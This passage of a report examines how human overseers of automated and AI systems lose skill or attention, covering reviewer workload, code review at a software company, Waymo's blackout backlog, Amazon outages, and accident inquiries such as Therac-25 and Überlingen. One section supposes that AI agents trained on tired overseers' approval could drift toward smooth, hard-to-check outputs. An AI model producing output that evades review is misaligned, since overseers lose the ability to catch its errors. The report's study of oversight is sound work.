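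The studies also counted different things. In Poland, doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the drop may have been mostly in small growths that the Norwegian study left out, but advanced adenomas were too rare to settle this. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady, though doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

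The Polish result is weak evidence that using AI makes experienced doctors lose skill at finding adenomas, but it is a good reason to measure unaided performance wherever people use AI routinely.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. Gan and Gan summarise several studies of how well pilots can still fly by hand. In *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues found that pilots who relied on automation retained their skill at controlling the aircraft better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position. This fits a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, which found that people lose unused cognitive skills faster than physical ones.

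That is a bad sign for people who check machines, because most of their work is cognitive. Code review, for example, involves no manual skill comparable to a pilot's handling of the controls.

Physical skills also need practice. In *Flying the needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. The researchers didn't assign the practice, so some pilots may have flown by hand more often because they were already good at it. Still, an organisation that keeps a few veterans as its reserve shouldn't assume a long career has preserved their skill.

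### Learning with the aid from the start

New staff may never learn the skills that experienced staff risk losing. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment on people learning to use an unfamiliar programming library. According to Gan and Gan, the effect of AI assistance on how well participants learned depended on how they used it. The experiment is about acquiring a skill, so it can't show how fast an experienced programmer would lose one.

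The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the individual doctors, the group did about as well at the end as at the start. That may be disappointing, since one might expect them to improve over about 17 months. But three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the study could easily have missed some learning.

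There is also some evidence that AI helps beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. An aid that points out growths trainees have overlooked may teach them what to look for, but they may learn much less if they wait for the aid to find the growths.

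### Why an organisation might let skill go

In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation could let its staff's skill disappear even after correctly predicting the loss and counting all the harm from missed errors.

In each period, the organisation in the model decides how much practice and training to pay for. Practice is costly because people work more slowly without the machine. If *K* is the staff's present skill, *q* the share that survives to the next period and *u* the skill added by practice and training, next period's skill is *qK* + *u*. The organisation chooses *u* to minimise the cost of maintaining skill plus the expected harm from missed errors.

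Skill affects detection through the signal detection formula, in which squared sensitivities add up:

*d*′² = 0.25 + *K* + *G*.

Here 0.25 is the contribution of people with no special training, and *G* is the contribution of the automated checker, which drops to zero when the checker fails. If the reviewers wrongly stop 5 percent of sound cases, the share of errors caught is Φ(*d*′ − 1.645), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a share.

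Suppose the staff's skill is 2.46. With no checker, one more unit of skill raises detection from 50 to 61 percent. With a weak checker (*G* = 2.25), it raises detection from 72 to 79 percent. With a strong one (*G* = 16), the gain is only about 0.1 points, because the checker and the existing staff already catch more than 99 percent of errors. Extra skill then adds almost no value on ordinary days, so the organisation pays for less of it.

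The table gives results for three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. In each, the checker works for a long time and then fails.

| Checker | Skill kept | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
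| Strong | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Gan and Gan calculated these percentages from parameters they chose for illustration, and nobody has measured the percentages themselves. They assumed, for example, that staff lose 15 percent of their skill each period and that the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, usually for several periods in a row. The direction of the result is more informative than its size.

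The organisation with the strong checker stops routine practice altogether, and when the checker fails, its staff do only slightly better than untrained people, who would catch about 13 percent of errors. Stopping practice isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because over many periods, including outages, this organisation misses 8.8 percent of errors, while the one with the weak checker misses 15 percent. It does worse only during outages, when it misses 41 percent and the other misses 23 percent.

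The decision looks much worse if errors are more common during outages. A large change to the payment company's software could both introduce faults and leave the analyser unable to scan the new code. An organisation that had assumed a steady rate of faults would then have kept too little skill. It would also keep too little from the public's point of view if others suffered most of the harm. In the model, an organisation that has the medium checker and bears only 30 percent of the harm catches 23 percent of errors when the checker fails, instead of 50 percent.

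An organisation could instead require its staff to be able to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. In the illustration, this requirement adds nothing to the total cost with the weak or medium checker, because the organisation already keeps enough skill to meet it. With the strong checker, it adds about 15 percent. The better the checker, the more the requirement raises the total cost above what it would be if the organisation chose its own level of skill.

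### When the result reverses

The model assumes that human skill adds something even while the checker works. If people were useful only during outages, improving the checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable. It also assumes that people and the checker provide independent evidence, and that everyone knows when the checker has failed. It leaves out automation bias, so it doesn't cover a reviewer who trusts a checker that gives wrong results without warning.

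A better checker reduces the value of reviewers' skill because each additional piece of evidence usually helps less than the one before. The opposite can happen when an organisation tolerates very few false alarms and detects few errors. Reviewers then stop a case only if it looks extremely suspicious, and neither the checker's evidence nor their own is usually enough. A better checker can bring more cases close to the threshold for stopping, where a little extra skill is enough to change the decision.

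In the model, this can happen only if the false-alarm rate is below about 2.3 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, it happens when people and the checker together catch between roughly 4 and 28 percent of errors. It cannot happen if the checker already catches half of errors with only untrained people beside it. An organisation would probably not hand much of its checking to a tool that does worse than that, so this exception may not matter much in practice. Tools that need expert interpretation are a more important exception. For example, a scanner that lists many possible faults may be more useful to someone who can tell which ones are real.

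Training can also keep staff from losing skill as checkers improve. If simulated cases maintain skill as well as routine work did, and cost less, an organisation can automate the work and still have skilled people in reserve. Gan and Gan cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. It is less certain that exercises can also reproduce the variety of ordinary work.

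No study has yet tested the model directly. The studies of pilots support its assumption that practice maintains skill, but the Polish study provides little evidence about it, because the doctors kept practising on the days without AI. Gan and Gan propose introducing a checker to teams in random order and tracking the teams' practice and unaided detection over time.

### Why a promise to retrain is not a reserve

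Training takes time, so an organisation that accepts the loss of skill and plans to train people if the checker fails will still need someone to check the work until they are trained.

Gan and Gan illustrate this with an organisation that needs a skill level of 1 throughout an outage. Its staff lose 10 percent of their skill each week. Training begins as soon as the checker fails but does not help until four weeks later, so if the checker fails in week 0, existing staff have to cover weeks 0 to 3 alone. A team that starts at 1 falls to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729, so it meets the requirement only in week 0.

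To have enough skill in week 3, a team that starts with *K* must satisfy

0.9³ × *K* ≥ 1, so *K* ≥ 1/0.729 ≈ 1.372.

The exponent is 3 because the team loses skill three times between week 0 and week 3. More generally, if training first helps after *L* periods and the team keeps a share *q* of its skill each period, its starting skill has to be the required level divided by *q* to the power *L* − 1.

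The same calculation applies to detection rates. In the earlier illustration, catching half of all errors without a checker takes a skill of about 2.46. With the 10 percent loss and four-week delay, a team that starts at that level would be catching about 41 percent by week 3. To catch at least half throughout, it would have to start by catching about 60 percent.

An organisation needs less than this if trainees are close to finishing when the checker fails, if outside experts can come quickly, or if staff regain skill by checking manually during the outage. It may need no human reserve if it can stop the work. The payment company could stop changing its code for four weeks, but a hospital can't stop treating patients while it trains a doctor.

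### Whether overseeing degrades the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that prolonged use of AI weakens the abilities people need to reliably supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves. They conclude that supervising these agents makes people worse at supervising them.

Their paper reviews other research and adds no new measurements. Much of the evidence concerns people who used AI for a task, not people who supervised it. They cite the Polish colonoscopy study, but not the Norwegian one. They also cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. Writing an essay is a different task from finding a mistake in one, and weaker connectivity doesn't show that someone would miss more mistakes.

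Interviews with software developers come closer to supporting the claim. Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026) found that experienced developers who supervised coding agents assumed that an agent's plan reliably showed what it would do, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are risky, but the developers might still find the errors if they looked, and interviews can't show whether they were better at it a year earlier. The paper also relies on personal accounts, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post, from people who found supervising AI dull or hard to concentrate on.

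The paper describes no study that tests people before and after months of supervising agents. Until someone runs such a study, the claim is a reasonable prediction from older research on automation, not an established effect. It could also be wrong for some kinds of oversight. A developer who carefully reads an agent's code every day may see more errors, and a wider range of them, than one who writes everything alone, though a developer who merely approves the code probably learns very little.

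Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also warn that weak oversight could make the agents harder to oversee. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which are even harder to check. This could happen without anyone intending it, but the paper gives no example of it.

The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that search engine users only have to judge the results, while an agent's overseer has to follow a plan in progress and authorise its steps. It adds that agents are changing too fast for people to get used to them. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but not to expect it to fail.

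The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* goes further than the evidence allows in claiming that in many cases overseers could no longer do the job without AI. It gives the plausible example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and becomes less able to notice what a contract leaves out, but it reports no test of such lawyers.

### Keeping people in practice

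Several of Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's remedies are meant to keep overseers' attention on each decision. Overseers would record their own view before seeing the agent's, answer questions about their assumptions when the stakes are high, and take enforced breaks. They would also be asked for approval only when a decision needs judgement, since people who approve too many things stop reading the requests. These measures may help someone who has the skill but isn't using it. The evidence for them is mixed, and doctors in the heart-sound experiment did no better overall when they had to answer before seeing the AI's advice.

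They recommend that people preserve the skill itself by regularly doing the task without AI, or by rotating between aided and unaided work. The pilot studies support this, since recent practice was the best predictor of how well pilots flew by hand. But the Polish clinics were already alternating between days with and without AI when unaided detection fell. If that fall was real, unaided work is not always enough, and people may also need to find out what they missed.

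Organisations may not keep up such practice voluntarily. In Gan and Gan's illustration, as the checker improves, routine practice disappears before training does, because a small amount of training adds skill at a lower cost than practice. An organisation that wants staff to keep doing some work unaided may therefore have to set a minimum amount, as regulators do for airline pilots and reactor operators. It may also have to stop managers from cutting that work, since they see its cost every week but its benefit only when the checker fails.

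## Workload of people overseeing deployed systems

Reviewers who have kept their skill still need enough time to use it. Suppose 120 refunds an hour at the payment company need a human check, and a proper check takes five minutes. The number of reviewers the company needs is

cases per hour × minutes per case ÷ 60,

which here gives 120 × 5 ÷ 60 = 10. The company employs 12, who can check 144 refunds an hour, so it has a little slack.

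Then a fault triples the cases to 360 an hour for three hours. The company now needs 30 reviewers to keep up. If its 12 reviewers keep spending five minutes on each case, the queue grows by 216 an hour and reaches 648. A refund that joins the queue then waits four and a half hours. Once cases fall back to 120 an hour, the reviewers can reduce the backlog by only 24 an hour, so clearing it takes another 27 hours. A team of 10 would never clear it, because they can review only the 120 new cases that arrive each hour.

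The reviewers could instead prevent a queue by spending two minutes on each case, but the miss rate would probably rise. Managers would notice a queue of 648 refunds but might easily overlook the shorter checks, because the records would show that someone had reviewed every refund on time. The company could also let some refunds through unchecked.

### When developers doubled their output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of changes per engineer accepted into the company's code. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 percent of changes as written by AI,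 and the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61.

The company's total number of changes grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company made up the difference mainly by using more automated review.

| Share of all changes | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
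| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the shift because the total number of changes grew so much. For every 100 changes at the start there were 310 at the end, so the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number that people reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, but most of the increase was approvals without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

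Reviewers who approved a change without comment may still have read it carefully, and they may have had less to say because the AI tool had already pointed out the obvious problems. Reviewers also seem to have taken AI-written changes seriously. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review, got about 9 percent more human comments, and took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging.

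Evidence from other organisations is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses code-review records from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it.

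The rate was much lower, under 30 percent, for the heaviest users of automation, whom the paper calls fleet operators. However, this group's rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agentic coding tools came into use. In a fixed set of active repositories, the rate fell to about 40 percent, which is probably a better estimate of the change.

### What steady merge and revert rates can show

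He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, which they regard as roughly stable, and the share that undid an earlier change declined slightly.

The merge rate is a poor measure of how well people review, since reviewers who approve everything will keep it high. Reverts are better evidence, because a faulty change can cause trouble however it passed review. But a fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it and undoes the change instead of repairing it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. Some of these fixes may have repaired faults in the new code, but He and colleagues had no data that could show this. In the week or two after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

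The revert rate also becomes less informative as the number of changes grows. Reverts per developer rose about 40 percent, but other changes increased even faster, so reverts didn't rise as a share of all changes. For a customer who suffers an outage each time a bad change gets through, the number of bad changes matters more than their share.

Even if the revert rate captured every fault that got through, a steady rate wouldn't show that people were reviewing as well as before. Suppose 10 percent of changes contain a fault and reviewers miss 20 percent of those, so 2 percent of changes are faulty and get through. An AI coding tool then cuts the share of faulty changes to 5 percent, but hurried reviewers start missing 40 percent of them, so the share that gets through is still 2 percent. If an update to the tool brings faults back to 10 percent, 4 percent of changes will be faulty and get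 through, twice as many as at the original miss rate. Testing reviewers with seeded errors would reveal their decline before this happened.

### Approval fatigue

Many AI agents ask for permission before certain steps, such as deleting a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes *approval fatigue*, in which users who get one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. These users are usually doing their own work as well. To judge a request properly, they may have to follow the agent's reasoning, its choice of tools and its changing plan, all of which an agent can produce faster than anyone can read.

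Part of the problem is a lack of time. If a developer runs four agents that each make 30 requests an hour, there are 120 requests an hour to judge. At one minute per request, that work requires two people. A single developer would have 30 seconds for each request and no time for anything else.

But approval fatigue can also set in when users have plenty of time. If almost every request is harmless, users learn that saying yes is nearly always right, and they get little reward for reading carefully. The capacity formula doesn't account for this because a minute of checking counts the same in it at the hundredth request as at the first.

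Users can have a high approval rate even if they read every request carefully. If 98 percent of an agent's requests are harmless, a perfect overseer approves 98 percent of all requests, while someone who approves everything without reading approves 100 percent. To tell them apart, a company has to check how users respond to the harmful 2 percent, for example by deliberately inserting errors in a test environment.

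Having an agent ask for approval less often can help, but only if the remaining requests include most of the harmful ones. Suppose an agent makes 300 requests a day, of which 6 are harmful, and its user can read 30 carefully. If the user picks those 30 at random and approves the rest unread, they will read an average of 0.6 harmful requests a day. If the developer's rules instead send the user only 30 requests, including 4 of the harmful ones, the user has a chance to stop those 4, but the agent will carry out the other 2 without asking.

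### Shortages in particular roles

An organisation can add many checkers and still see the workload of the people overseeing them rise. At the machine-learning conference ICLR, the number of reviewers grew faster than submissions, but submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. Gan and Gan note that ICLR had just introduced reciprocal reviewing, which requires people who submit papers to review other papers, but that this requirement didn't cover area chairs. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, showed the same pattern.

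An area chair working the same hours as before would have about 18 percent less time for each submission. Extra reviewers do little to relieve this, because area chairs still have to reconcile conflicting reports. The chairs' work could become harder if many of the new reviewers are inexperienced. The conference's figures measure only workload, not whether its decisions got worse.

### The San Francisco power cut

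Staffing for an average hour is especially risky when one event can make many machines need help at once. Waymo designed its driverless cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for a reply. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a statement from the following week, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

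Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that some traffic lights had failed by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm the requests rose well above their usual level, staff took longer to answer, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

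The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported after a city hearing in March that at least three Waymo cars had directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. SFCTA also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this appears to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

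Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for police and fire crews, who needed its help to get the stalled cars moved. City officials described one response that took almost an hour.

Outsiders can't work out how many more staff Waymo would have needed. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company at first declined to disclose the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets. Waymo published the number of stops three weeks later, but in March it still declined to disclose how many remote staff it had per car.

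In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, each car asks for help once every four hours and each answer takes one minute. Four people can handle the resulting 200 requests an hour. If a power cut makes each car ask three times an hour, there are 2,400 requests an hour, which would take 40 people. Waiting cars may also hold up other cars, which then need help too.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can now also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there request confirmation less often. The company introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was much smaller. Dropping many of them may well be sensible, but it removes a human check. The 7,000 crossings are limited evidence that the cars can cross without human help, because the figure includes only successful crossings and staff may have confirmed some of them.

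These changes deal with dark traffic lights, but the next emergency may pose different problems. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now require some proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. Waymo told the commission that the power cut had raised no safety or reliability issues that its new rules needed to address.

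### Amazon's outages

In February 2026, GeekWire reported that Amazon disputed a Financial Times claim that the company's AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services. Amazon said there had been only one, in December 2025, which affected a single cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. It blamed misconfigured access controls, which it said could happen with any developer tool or by hand. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones customers use.

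A second dispute followed in March. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four severe incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week, including six hours when customers couldn't check out. According to the Financial Times, an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter, but someone deleted the reference before managers met to discuss the outages.

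Amazon replied that none of the incidents discussed at the meeting involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still considers the cause unrelated to AI, because its own systems let one team's mistake spread further than it should have.

Both the tool's advice and the systems that let the mistake spread were part of the problem. The engineer seems to have made the kind of commission error that Skitka and her colleagues produced in the laboratory. The two accounts could both be accurate, because Amazon's reply covers about a week of outages, while the deleted reference concerned a pattern over several months. Outsiders would need the incident records to tell how often AI-assisted changes contributed.

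Accounts also differ on what review Amazon added. The Decoder, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026). Roytburg cites documents obtained by CNBC in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that engineers would need two reviews for changes to 335 critical systems during a 90-day "code safety reset". Amazon's denial may be consistent with these reports, because a rule for critical systems could cover all changes, whether or not anyone used AI.

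None of these accounts shows how many changes each reviewer had to check, so the outages aren't evidence that Amazon's reviewers were overworked. Amazon had announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts between October and January, but Roytburg gives no evidence that the people who left would have caught these mistakes.

A rule requiring senior approval could create a shortage of reviewers. Suppose a senior engineer has to approve every change by five colleagues, and each approval takes 15 minutes. The approvals would take about 27 hours a month at the rate of changes He and colleagues measured in early 2025, and about 55 hours, or a third of the engineer's working time, at the April 2026 rate. The company would then have to hire more senior engineers, require their approval for fewer changes, or accept quicker checks.

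More review may not have prevented the outage that began with the wiki, either. A reviewer who relied on the same outdated page would probably have approved the engineer's mistake, but a colleague who knew from experience that the page was wrong could have caught it.

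## Accident and inquiry reports

Outsiders couldn't determine what had caused Amazon's outages because they didn't have the incident records. Official investigators can usually get such records, and after a serious accident they may spend more than a year working out which checks were in place and what each person knew. In four well-documented cases, an organisation had removed or disabled checks before people came to harm. The evidence that the missing checks would have prevented the harm is much stronger in some cases than in others.

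### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known cases between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

A turntable in the Therac-25 moved different equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. If a strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous dose. BTW Media, a technology news site, reports that AECL's earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, could run without their computers and kept the standard hardware interlocks, which prevent unsafe operation. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and replaced many of the interlocks with software checks.

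The software therefore both ran the machine and checked it, and nothing independent tested whether it was working properly. The beam was too strong for the instruments that measured the dose, which gave a low reading, so operators had no way to see that anything was wrong. Leveson and Turner think that engineers trusted software too much. AECL's first safety analysis left the software out, although safety depended almost entirely on it.

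Some of the software's faults depended on timing. One appeared only if an operator edited the treatment settings within a very short window, and thousands of hours of use in the factory and hospitals hadn't exposed it. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the Therac-20 contained the same error that investigators linked to deaths in Tyler, Texas. In that machine, the error could trip a fuse or breaker, but separate protective circuits kept the beam off.

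Accidents rarely allow a comparison this close to a controlled one. The interlocks would very probably have prevented the Tyler deaths, because they stopped the same error from hurting anyone on the older machine. The evidence is weaker for the other overdoses, because a later one in Yakima, Washington, came from a different software error and the causes of the earliest ones are less certain.

AECL at first looked for a single faulty part. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, it blamed a small switch, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the failure. It claimed its repair had made the machine 100,000 times safer, but more overdoses followed. In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that correcting the known software errors was not enough and demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. An FDA director wrote in an internal memo that the agency could not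 find every way the software might fail. AECL also added a circuit that shuts off the beam after one dangerous pulse, whatever caused it.

### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for both aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators (BFU), sets out the protection the aircraft should have had.

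Two controllers normally worked the night shift in Zurich. Their screens showed an alert about two minutes before any two aircraft would come too close, and an alarm sounded if they did. Neighbouring centres could phone Zurich on direct lines. The two aircraft involved also carried TCAS, a system that tells one crew to climb and the other to descend when a collision threatens.

Much of this protection was missing that night. At about 21:15 (UTC, two hours behind local time) one controller went to rest in a lounge out of calling distance, as controllers had done for years with management's knowledge. Technicians were changing how the control system divided the airspace, and by 21:18 their work had disabled the screen alert. A few minutes later they switched off the direct telephone lines. The remaining controller then had to guide a delayed flight into Friedrichshafen from a second workstation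 with its own radio frequency, so he kept moving between the two workstations.

Nobody had told the controller clearly what the work would disable. One memo said that controllers would have to use a backup mode, but not that this mode lacked the screen alert. None of the notices mentioned the telephones, and both controllers said they didn't know of the written instructions. A coordinator and a system manager were on duty to help during the work, but the controller didn't know why they were there.

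Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the danger on their screens. Their alert went off 128 seconds before the collision, and they called Zurich eleven times without getting through. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* adds that the backup telephone system had been programmed incorrectly. The Karlsruhe controllers could in theory have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but their rules required them to consult Zurich first.

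Zurich's audible alarm went off 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it. The controller had already noticed the danger, though too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, and told the Russian crew to descend. TCAS then issued an instruction to climb to the Russian crew and an instruction to descend to the Boeing's crew. The Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

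The BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Russian crew's response to TCAS as the immediate causes. It also blamed the Swiss air traffic company for tolerating one-person night shifts, and found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

A working telephone would probably have prevented the collision. Karlsruhe began calling almost two minutes beforehand, and an aircraft climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute, the rate TCAS initially specifies, changes height by 1,000 feet in 40 seconds. A second controller would probably have helped too, because one could have watched the high-altitude traffic while the other guided the delayed flight. The screen alert might have been enough, but only if the controller had been looking at the screen.

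The accident also supports Perrow's warning that safeguards can interact in ways nobody planned. Both aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet and collided about 1,100 feet lower. If only one had descended, it would have passed well below the other. Either the controller's instruction or the TCAS advice alone would therefore probably have kept them apart.

### Tempe

In 2018 Uber was testing self-driving cars on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. On the evening of 18 March, one of the cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

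Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and combined the two jobs so that it could run more cars.

The cars were Volvos with factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking. Uber disabled both features whenever its own software was driving, because radar signals from the Volvo and Uber systems could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

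Uber's software was a poor substitute. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and stopped using her earlier positions each time the classification changed. After detecting an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to give the operator time to take over. It also wouldn't brake hard if that could only make a crash less severe, not prevent it. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact.

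Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's path. The car's automatic braking avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three, compared with 39 in the actual crash. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the crash with a dummy on a test track and also found that a standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed considerably. The automatic braking would probably have saved her life if it had not been disabled. Nine months after the crash, Uber had the Volvo system working alongside its own, after changing the frequency of its radars.

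The evidence about the missing employee is less direct. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond. A colleague busy with a laptop might have missed her, and people sometimes check less when they have a partner. But the operator could hardly have streamed a show for the whole trip with someone beside her, since Uber's rules forbade it. A second person would probably have prevented the crash, mainly because the operator would have watched the road.

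Taking that person out of the car probably weakened another check. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. When an operator was alone, nobody else was in the car to see a violation and report it. Uber knew about the problem, because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

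The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety procedures and supervision as contributing factors. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, though streaming a show goes well beyond the lapses psychologists have produced in laboratories.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did harm for years without any equipment failing. The government started it in 2015 as a budget measure to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to 2010. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, the scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which gave inaccurate results as the government used it.

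Income averaging spreads a person's earnings evenly over a period. If someone correctly claims benefits for the first half of a year and then earns 26,000 dollars in the second half, averaging assigns them 1,000 dollars in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so they appear to have had undeclared earnings while on benefits. An official who checked the job's dates would see the mistake at once.

The scheme took officials out of this step. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. Often, only the people who received the notices could then spot an error. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week by late 2016. The scheme was already under heavy public criticism, but according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview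 of the inquiry's report, the government kept raising debts from averaging alone until November 2019.

In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Restoring the officials might not have prevented the false debts. If managers had told them to treat the averages as proof, they would have raised the same debts. To prevent this, the officials would have needed other evidence, such as payslips, and the authority to drop a case.

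Having officials review each case would at least have slowed the scheme down. At half an hour per case, reviewing 20,000 notices a week would take about 270 full-time staff. With fewer staff, the department would have raised fewer false debts before the complaints came in.

### How one change removes several checks

In all four cases, a single decision took away more protection than it appeared to.

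| Case | Change | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Software replaces many hardware interlocks | A barrier against a misplaced beam, and a check that didn't depend on the software |
| Überlingen | Maintenance on the control system | The screen alert, automatic matching of radar targets with flight plans, and telephone warnings from other centres |
| Tempe | One employee in each car | Another person watching the road, a reminder to pay attention, and a witness who could report phone use |
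| Robodebt | Automated debt notices | A look at each case, and a limit on how fast errors could spread |

The Zurich technicians' work may also have made the controller busier, because his instructions required him to telephone Friedrichshafen about each arriving flight and the direct lines were off that night. During the San Francisco power cut, too, one event slowed both Waymo's responses to its cars and its hotline for fire crews.

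Planners can easily miss these combined effects when they list the systems they are changing. BFU notes that the instructions for the Zurich work did not list its effects on each workstation. Such a list would have shown that the person at the southern workstation would have no screen alert or direct telephone lines, and anyone who knew about the one-person night shifts could have seen the danger.

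### Faults that other checks had hidden

The Therac-20's good record depended on both its software and its interlocks, so it did not show that the software was safe on its own. Each tripped fuse could have been a sign of the software error, but a clinic might easily have mistaken it for a minor electrical fault.

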